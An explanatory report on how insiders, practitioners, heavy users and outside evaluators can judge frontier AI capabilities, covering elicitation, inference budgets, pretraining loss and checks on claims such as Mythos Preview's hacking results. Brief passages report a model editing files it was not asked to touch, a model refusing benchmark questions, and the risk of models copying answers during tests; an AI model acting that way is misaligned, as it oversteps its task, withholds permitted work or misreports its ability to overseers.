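# What lab insiders, practitioners and heavy users can each know about AI model capabilities

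## Who is in a position to judge what an AI model can do?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build them, and people use them to write text and code, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks with software tools. Governments, employers and the public need to know how good these models are, and much of what they hear comes from three groups. Insiders are current or former employees of the companies that build frontier models. Practitioners use models for work in a field where they are skilled, such as programming or medicine, and can judge the results. Heavy users spend many hours a week with models, whether or not they know the subject matter. Because these groups see different evidence, their members can honestly give different accounts of the same model.

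### Capability, benchmarks and elicitation

Some of the disagreement comes from the words "can do". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, defines capabilities as the tasks that a system can perform, and how competently it performs them, "in specific conditions". For an AI model, the conditions include the wording of the request, the software tools it can use and how much computing someone will pay for.

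Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, consists of 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects, most of them hard even for specialists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the document of test results released with the model, reports that the model scored 60.9% on this exam by reasoning alone and 65.0% when it could also search the web and run code.

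Elicitation means getting a model to show its full capability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques. Evaluators can prompt the model to plan, give it access to a command line or the internet, or collect several answers and keep the best. They can also run the model in software that makes it revise its work, have several copies criticise one another, or train the model further. According to AISI, elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training.

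Giving a model more computing while it works can make a far larger difference than the four points that tools added on Humanity's Last Exam. Evaluators measure this computing in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and usually cap the number per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. One recent model managed tasks of about 40 minutes with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 4 hours with 50 million.

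Larger inference budgets also help on tasks other than hacking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks from software engineering, mathematics, medicine, cybersecurity and general expert knowledge. Larger budgets brought substantial gains in several of these fields, and newer models scored higher than older ones when budgets were large. The team compares the usual practice of allowing a modest budget and a single submission to testing a human expert under severe time pressure.

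More computing does not help everywhere, though. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget. On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 scored best at a medium effort setting. At higher settings its code kept getting more correct, but it also made small changes to files it had not been asked to touch, which the benchmark counts as failures. Whether the lower score reflects a loss of capability depends on what the user wanted from the model.

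When a member of the public reports that a model can't do something, a safety filter may have blocked the request. Anthropic releases the same underlying model in two forms: Claude Fable for everyone, with filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos for vetted organisations, with looser filters. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of technical command-line tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, with a standard error of up to two points on each. An earlier version, Claude Fable 5, refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Its standing dropped significantly on tests that counted refusals as failures.

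Or price may have limited what they saw. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports results at the model's maximum effort setting, where an average task in the testing firm's index took 44 minutes and cost $26.54. Few people with a casual question will see the model work under those conditions.

A single genuine success therefore shows that a capability exists, though perhaps an unreliable one, whereas a failure shows only that the particular set-up did not bring it out. AISI has a simulated network attack, The Last Ones, that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model AISI tested could finish it on a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported in good faith that the models could not do it. Successes need checking too, since a model may have found the answers instead of working them out. When Anthropic ran Humanity's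 Last Exam with web search, it blocked sites known to discuss the exam and had another model check the transcripts for copied answers.

### Where the groups overlap

Lab staff are usually heavy users themselves. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) collects what companies have revealed about their own use of models. Anthropic described one model, Mythos Preview, as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and put the mean productivity uplift (the gain in speed or quality from using AI) among its staff at four times. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, before release, the new model helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

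Many insiders are also practitioners, because building AI is largely software work. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Cherny called Fable 5 the biggest step up since Opus 4.5. After Opus 4.5 was released, Cherny uninstalled a conventional code editor after not needing it for weeks. Cherny is an insider, a software practitioner and a heavy user, but was also talking about an employer's product.

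When someone belongs to more than one of these groups, it helps to ask which role a given statement draws on. A lab employee who says the model now writes nearly all of their code is speaking as a practitioner, and a programmer at a bank could report the same thing. That experience doesn't qualify either of them to judge the model's abilities in medicine or law. Only an insider can add knowledge from inside the company, such as internal test results or how a model performs before its public release. Reports from the three groups are also not independent evidence if the same few hundred people in software supply most of them.

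Heavy users outside the companies have the advantage of variety, but what they notice depends on what they ask for. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and compares new models closely, judged that Fable 5.2 would not be appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper related model, for most purposes. He recommended the stronger model for difficult, complex or long tasks. Someone who uses AI all day for emails and summaries could therefore miss the improvement.

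Outside evaluators are a useful comparison for all three groups. These organisations, such as AISI, test models or review a developer's claims without being part of the developer. They have less access than insiders, but they control their test conditions and can describe them. In its guidance for such evaluators, the international network NAAIMES (2026) treats elicitation experiments as a normal step in running a test.

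### Four kinds of claim

People often switch from one kind of claim about AI to another without saying so. In hacking, for example, "With 30 million tokens, this model can finish The Last Ones" is a claim about how the model performs now on a particular task, and anyone with access and money could check it.

A model can often do more than it has shown if someone tries harder to elicit its abilities. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their techniques simple, so their scores are a lower bound on what the models could do. The claim that a model could do more is also hard to refute, because a sceptic can't try every technique.

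A forecast such as "Next year's models will handle attacks that take an expert a week" has the same problems as the measurements it is based on. AISI had used tests capped at 2.5 million tokens to estimate that the length of hacking task frontier models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. When its researchers raised the cap to 50 million, the trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper. Two forecasters could therefore project different trends from the same models without either making an arithmetical mistake.

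"Companies will suffer more break-ins" is a claim about effects on society, and AI experts can judge only part of it from their expertise. Whether it is true depends on the models, but also on what attackers can afford and how fast defenders adapt.

| Kind of claim | Insiders can observe | Practitioners can observe | Heavy users can observe | Outside evaluators can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
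| What a model does now on a given task | Internal test scores, records of use, their own work, including work with unreleased models | Whether the output is correct and usable by the standards of their field | Recurring strengths and failures across many everyday tasks, though not always whether a specialist answer is right | Scores under known conditions, mostly on released models and sometimes on models a developer shares early |
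| What it could do with better elicitation | Runs with very large budgets, further training, versions without safeguards | What expert instructions and the tools of the trade add | Which prompts and settings help, within the limits of their subscription | How scores change with budget, tools and repeated attempts |
| What the next models will do | Early results from models in training, research plans | Only the pattern of past releases | Only the pattern of past releases | Measured trends across releases |
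| What effect this has on work and society | Changes inside their own company, overall patterns in customers' use | Changes in their own job and workplace | Changes in their own habits | Whatever field studies and surveys they run |

Insiders have the widest view in the first three rows. The bottom row is different because none of the groups in the table can see society as a whole, and an AI company is one of the least typical workplaces.

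### What developers know and policymakers do not

The report by Bengio and colleagues lists information asymmetry, where one party holds relevant facts that another lacks, as one of four broad obstacles to managing AI risks. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose along the way and how the model did on internal tests, but they keep much of this private. The report accepts that companies have legitimate reasons for doing so, including intellectual property and security, but notes that secrecy can also hide bad practice, such as training on copyrighted or unlicensed material.

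Outsiders cannot learn what insiders know by building a comparable model, because it costs too much. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and project that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend holds. They also report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues note that the law does not specify what information about those internal models a company should disclose.

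Policymakers therefore face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". They may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, but harm may occur before they have firm evidence if they wait for it.

Developers, however, do not have the full answer themselves. According to the same report, they cannot always predict which behaviours a new model will develop in training, and good benchmark scores do not reliably predict good performance in real use. In one study it cites, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. A doctor who uses such a model to help answer patients' questions might notice these errors before its developer does.

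### How far testimony should move a belief

Most people will never run these tests, so they have to decide how much to believe those who have. In probability theory, the odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A listener who hears testimony should multiply their prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the testimony is if the claim is true than if it is false. The result is their posterior odds. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's next model will be a large advance, which is odds of 1 to 4, and an employee then says that it will be. If employees would say so 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 3, and the odds rise to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. But testimony is no evidence for a claim if people would be just as likely to give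 it when the claim is false, even if the claim turns out to be right. If employees, who may own shares and believe in the project, would say so 90% of the time either way, the ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 20%.

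## What can lab staff see that outsiders cannot?

Lab staff work with unreleased models, so an employee who says that a company's next model will be a large advance may already have been using it for weeks. Staff also read test results that the company may never publish, and they can know which training runs failed and how much computing the next one will get. Some also see the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, which helps them forecast a model's strength before training ends. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their loss records in late 2026, which gave outsiders a rare chance to judge how useful such evidence is.

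### Unreleased models and internal tests

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published charts that include three points labeled only as internal models. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026), the models date from August, September and November 2026, and Anthropic had released none of them. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released, on the company's overall measure of capability. Outsiders debating how good Anthropic's models had become that week were therefore discussing an older system.

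Staff learn about such models mostly by working with them. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used Codex, the company's programming tool, to monitor and debug the training run for new Codex releases. Researchers who use the tool this way learn how often it loses track of a long task and how much of its work they have to redo, which is hard to tell from a table of scores.

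Lab staff can also see benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one number. The company can use it to compare its unreleased models with rivals' public ones, while outsiders can test only the models they have access to.

Some facts about capability hardly show up in public tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which hands a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. That fast progress doesn't show how much a lab's own research has sped up. Anthropic argues that finding this out requires direct evidence from inside AI companies.

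The nonprofit evaluator METR examined such evidence at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. It adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure what to make of it, so insiders can have far more evidence than outsiders and still not know the answer.

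### How long do models stay inside?

The length of the insiders' lead is hard to pin down, because companies can describe internal use without dating it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A few cases do have usable dates:

- OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work on GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, as Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, recount.
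- OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, with test scores, on December 20, 2024, and released it on April 16, 2025. Staff had a version of it for nearly four months before the public did, and presumably for longer.
- Anthropic's internal model of August 2026 was still unreleased in early December, at least three months later.
- OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics in September 2026. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses from the labels on an OpenAI chart that the model behind it was GPT-6.2 Astra or a sibling built on the same pretraining. GPT-6.2 Astra was available to the public by mid-November, so if the guess is right, the lead may have been about two months.

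A reasonable estimate for a major model is three or four months, with a range of about two to six. The estimate is rough because two of the four cases give only minimum figures, one is based on a guess, and all four involve models important enough for people to write about. Minor updates may come out much faster.

A lead in months also doesn't always mean a large lead in ability. In *dprkay's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, dprkay (2026) noticed that two unreleased models had the same dates as public ones on a graph of Anthropic's models from METR's assessment. dprkay took each pair to be different versions of one pretrained model. The two models in each pair were 1.6 to 1.7 points apart on Anthropic's index, which was rising by 29 points a year, so the difference was equal to about three weeks of progress. At the same rate, a model that really was four months ahead would lead by almost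 ten points.

### Will labs keep their best models to themselves?

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers, including seven who worked at frontier companies and four who used to. They asked what labs would do with models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six said it would depend, for instance on the company or on government action. The higher figure in the paper's abstract, 17 of 25, includes everyone who expected models with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments.

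The most common argument for secrecy, made in 12 interviews, was that selling such a model would speed up a company's competitors. Ten participants cited limited computing power, because chips that serve customers can't run experiments at the same time. One former lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research that would otherwise take $1,000,000 in salaries. Six participants mentioned security, including the risk that others would copy a released model's abilities by training on its answers.

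Ten participants, however, said labs have a financial reason not to hold models back, because they have to show investors that revenue is growing. As one startup founder put it, "Holding a model back is expensive." Participants also expected leaks and noted that labs like to boast.

These forecasts come from a small group that was probably more interested in the subject than most, since Field and colleagues found some of the 182 researchers they invited by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement". They also had an AI model, Claude, sort the answers into categories. Still, events since then look most like the middle position. Labs have kept releasing strong models because they need the income, while their staff work with stronger ones. One participant had described how a lab could do both by training a large model, keeping it in-house, and selling cheaper models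 that have learned from it.

### Pretraining loss

Staff who use a model early learn about that model, but they need other evidence to forecast models that don't exist yet. The most systematic kind is the pretraining loss.

Developers train a model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. During reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as science problems and programming, and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. The pretraining loss measures the model's prediction error between the two stages, on text that the developer kept out of the training data, so a lower loss is better.

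*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model "I really like", looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate" as the next token, and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average of this value over all the tokens in the test. If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the values would be 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss would be 0.77. Loss calculated this way is also called log-perplexity.

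A frontier training run costs too much to use as an experiment, so developers experiment on small runs and extrapolate. They fix a recipe, meaning the design of the model and the mix of training text, and train several small models with it, each on more computing than the last. They measure every model's loss on the same held-out text. Then they fit a curve to the results and extend it to the budget of the large run. A common form for the curve is:

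L(C) = L0 + a·C^(-b)

Here C is the amount of computing used in training, and L(C) is the resulting loss. L0 is the loss that would remain however much computing the developer used, because text is never perfectly predictable. The constant a is how far the loss is above L0 when C equals 1, and the exponent b sets how quickly the loss approaches L0 as C increases.

Suppose a lab measures C in multiples of its smallest run and gets the following results. The numbers are invented.

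| Computing, C | Loss | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.400 | Measured |
| 10 | 1.235 | Measured |
| 100 | 1.105 | Measured |
| 1,000,000 | 0.80 | Predicted |

Increasing computing from 1 to 10 lowers the loss by 0.165, and the next increase, from 10 to 100, lowers it by 0.130, about 79% as much. On this curve, every tenfold increase in computing therefore leaves 79% of the gap between the loss and its floor, L0. Since 10^(-0.1) is 0.79, b is about 0.1. The first increase closed 21% of the gap and lowered the loss by 0.165, so the whole gap was about 0.8. So a is 0.8, and L0 is 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6. For the large run, C^(-b) is 0.25, and the predicted loss is 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.80.

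The prediction is sensitive to small errors. If the lab had measured the third run at 1.110 instead of 1.105, the same method would have given 0.84. That is a good reason to fit the curve to more than three runs. The prediction also assumes that the recipe works the same way at full size, which the lab can't be sure of until it tries.

OpenAI showed in 2023 that the method could work on a frontier model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says the company fitted a curve of this form to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4. Its forecast, made shortly after GPT-4's training began, closely matched the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code. But the report withheld the amount of computing, the size of the model and the details of its training data, so outsiders could not make the forecast themselves.

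### OpenAI's loss record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed loss as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards, and released OpenAI's own figures as a start (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki acknowledged that releasing them gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

The test text again came from OpenAI's own code. The results listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) include losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Raschka's calculation can be reversed to convert a loss into the probability that the model typically gave the correct token. That probability is 37% at a loss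 of 0.99, 40% at 0.91, 47% at 0.76, and about 50% at 0.70.

METR's staff fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The multiple depends on the fit, and METR puts it at about four to ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

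Under the formula, if a developer multiplies its computing by the same factor every year and changes nothing else, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks by the same percentage each year, so the loss falls by a smaller amount each year. An acceleration therefore means that computing grew faster than before, the recipe improved, or the measurement was wrong.

The measurement has known weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the figures may not correct for GPT-4o splitting text into tokens differently from GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the whole curve might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the set of held-out text is small.

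### Failed runs and computing plans

OpenAI's staff are in a much better position than anyone else to check a more ordinary explanation. gw argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, very close to the bend in METR's graph. On gw's account, OpenAI then applied its accumulated research to computing power it already had, and the loss fell quickly because the company was catching up. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

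OpenAI's record fits this explanation fairly well. Mowshowitz points out that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Anthropic's record partly supports the explanation. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that some of the difference may come from the earlier years, when OpenAI's curve was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. But if OpenAI's recovery were the whole explanation, Anthropic's curve should not have steepened at all.

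People who worked on pretraining at OpenAI in 2024 would have known about failed runs as they happened. The public saw only the models that worked well enough to release, and had to infer the failures from rumours and gaps between releases. This matters for forecasting because a slow year could mean either that a method has reached its limit or that engineers haven't yet found a bug.

Outsiders have also misjudged how much computing goes into training. On the day Anthropic published its loss curve, its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each used less than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, and often far less. He said people tended to overestimate the figure, 机器之心 reports. Those people had been putting too large a C into the formula, and so giving too little credit to improvements in the recipe. An analyst who made that mistake would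 expect progress to slow as soon as companies ran short of chips.

Plans for future runs are even more sensitive. Charnock and colleagues observe that details about computing can reveal a new pretraining run to competitors well before any release. They suggest that developers disclose how much of their internal computing goes to internally used models, which would help outsiders forecast what those models can do. Forecasts also depend on training schedules. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November 2026, citing concerns about AI systems improving themselves. Anthropic made this delay public, but a company could easily keep one secret, and then only its staff would know to move their forecasts to a later date.

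### Why loss doesn't say what a model will be able to do

Loss has been a useful guide to overall progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks became obsolete, and that improvements in loss have come with advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. But loss is an average over every token in the test, so a model can lower it by becoming slightly more confident about thousands of routine tokens or by correcting its mistakes on a few difficult steps. Both can lower the average by the same amount, but only the second would let the model finish a proof.

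Loss also doesn't capture what happens after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), while agreeing that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. According to Faisal's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of 0.902 to 0.904, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. Much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, which barely changed the loss. Someone at OpenAI who had seen only the loss figures would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for what a model can do, but not a maximum.

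The reverse happened in 2026. OpenAI's loss fell much faster, but Techkoll reports no break at that time in the trend of either the Epoch index or METR's own capability index. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note of December 5, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. They think models also differ in how well they use additional tokens while working on a problem. A model that gets better at this can score higher with almost no change in loss, and the balance between this source of progress and lower loss has shifted over time at OpenAI. If they are right, a forecaster needs to know how well models use additional tokens as well as how far loss has fallen.

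Even a perfect forecast of loss would not show which abilities will appear when. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki could connect 0.76 with breakthroughs in mathematics because they had already happened.

OpenAI had run into this problem with GPT-4. Besides the loss, it successfully forecast how often the model would solve a selection of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It also described a test called hindsight neglect, in which a model must judge whether a past bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at this test as they grew, so the trend suggested GPT-4 would do badly, but it did very well.

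### Where lab staff are outsiders too

Few employees can see all of this evidence. A company that redacts an outside assessment for fear of leaks has the same reason to limit what its own staff can look up. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report roughly how many employees can use each internal model, how senior they are, and whether access comes in tiers. At a company with strict tiers, someone who works on the billing system or a consumer app may know little more about the next pretraining run than a customer does. Working at a lab is therefore weak evidence by itself that someone knows what its models can do. It helps to know which team the person is on, whether they have used the model in question, and whether they have seen its results or only heard colleagues talk about them.

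Insiders at one company are outsiders at every other. If OpenAI's rivals had already known its loss figures, publishing them would have done it no harm. Even now, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic can't directly compare results, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. An Anthropic employee can compare the shapes of their loss curves, but can't tell from them which company has the better pretrained model. An employee who says "we are ahead" knows their own company's models in detail, but knows the other company's mostly through public releases, which may be months old.

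Lab staff know least about how well models do work unlike their own. OpenAI's test text is code from its own programmers, and the internal use that companies describe is mostly programming and AI research. A model that does well at such work may not be able to read a scan, draft a contract that holds up in court or notice inconsistencies in a patient's account, and a lower loss on OpenAI's code is only indirect evidence that it can. A radiologist or lawyer with access to the previous model may know more about these abilities than the people training the next one.

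## How have claims about unreleased models held up once others could check them?

Outsiders can check a company's claims about an unreleased model only after the company releases the model, gives an outside evaluator access, or publishes something the model produced. OpenAI and Anthropic made several prominent claims about unreleased models between December 2024 and December 2026, and some have held up much better than others.

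### o3 and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI wrote and keeps private. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it said the model had solved more than 25% of them, at a time when most rival models scored around 2%. In April 2025, two days after o3's public release, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*.

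The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI made up the higher one. OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of o3, possibly with more computing on each problem, and FrontierMath had changed since December. The December figure may well have been accurate for that model and those settings, but it misled anyone who took it to describe the product they could later buy.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the benchmark's questions, owned them, and had the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI can use those 50 to look for cheating, because a model that had memorised answers would do much worse on them than on the other 250. But on a set of 50, a model that can really solve 25% of such problems would typically score between 13% and 37%, so only a large difference would stand out.

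Even a correct score on a private test is hard to interpret. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that some of the problems proved unexpectedly simple for AI. If a new model's score jumped from 30% to 60%, an outsider couldn't tell whether it had improved slightly or had reached a researcher's level at writing proofs. According to the post, the only option was to wait for the release and try a few problems.

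### The 2025 mathematical olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The model worked for two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access and earned 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Only 26 of the 630 contestants did better, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*.

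This time OpenAI published the model's full solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* notes that they were on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents, so mathematicians could check them without access to the model.

Critics objected mainly to the marking, which OpenAI had arranged itself. Three former medallists marked each proof independently and then agreed on a score. TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* reports that Thang Luong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said OpenAI had not followed the official marking guidelines. The organisers had also asked AI companies to hold their results until July 28, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. Luong worked for a competitor, but his point about marking was fair, because the model would have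 missed gold if a stricter marker had taken off a single point. But Google DeepMind's own system also scored 35 that year, which made OpenAI's result easier to believe.

Readers could not verify everything OpenAI said from the proofs. They had to take the company's word for the contest conditions. They also could not tell from a correct proof how the model was trained, so they had to trust Wei's statement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, that the result came from advances in general-purpose training and not from methods built for one task.

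### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, lists on a website. Bloom hoped that modern techniques would solve the more obscure ones and leave a core of difficult problems (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the list went from "open" to "solved", in some cases because someone had found or verified a years-old solution.

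In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had made headway on ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and significant partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, went further, writing that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had only found existing papers that solved them. The Decoder adds that "open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

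Unlike the models in the other cases, GPT-5 was already public by then, so anyone could have repeated the search. Nobody needed to, because Bloom knew the list well enough to correct the claim almost immediately. Sellke's wording was accurate but easy to misread, and an executive introduced the error when restating it. GPT-5's search was still useful, since finding a forgotten paper on an obscure problem can save a mathematician weeks of work, but that is a different capability from solving the problem.

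### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous to release to the public. About 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, received access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and could write exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. Given flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced working exploits 181 times, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

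Outsiders could check a few of the findings straight away. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A fix already existed, so the Anthropic team could explain the flaw step by step. But over 99% of the flaws had no fix yet, and publishing the details would have helped attackers.

For some of these, Anthropic published a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a document. In practice, nobody can write a different document with the same hash, so once Anthropic publishes the document, readers can recompute the hash and confirm that the company already had the document in April. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's developers, which meant by August 20 for a flaw reported on the day of the announcement. A matching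 hash doesn't show that the flaw is serious or that Anthropic has thousands more.

Anthropic relied on a sample to support its claim that the model had found thousands of flaws. Contractors reviewed 198 reports by hand and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie called the published examples a "highlight reel" and objected that nobody outside knew how often the model raised false alarms. The 89% figure doesn't resolve their objection, because Anthropic used another copy of the model to screen out weak reports and then sent the contractors the most severe ones. Their ratings are therefore weak evidence about the model's unfiltered output. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a much more hostile blog post, complains that the model's 244-page system card has no count of previously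 unknown flaws.

Outside evaluators could test the model's skills directly. METR had tested an early version in March and estimated that it could complete tasks that take a human at least 16 hours about half of the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos, Palo Alto Networks warns* reports a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, which is wide because the model had reached the limits of METR's tests.

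The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It couldn't finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that by mid-May AISI had tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI cautioned that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

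The fullest review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), came two months after the announcement. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them tests of writing exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Some of the scores came from the developers, but AISI's results support the same conclusion. The review also explained why some sceptics had found the model no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They had relied on tests of an early internal version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the Glasswing partners received a much stronger version under the same name.

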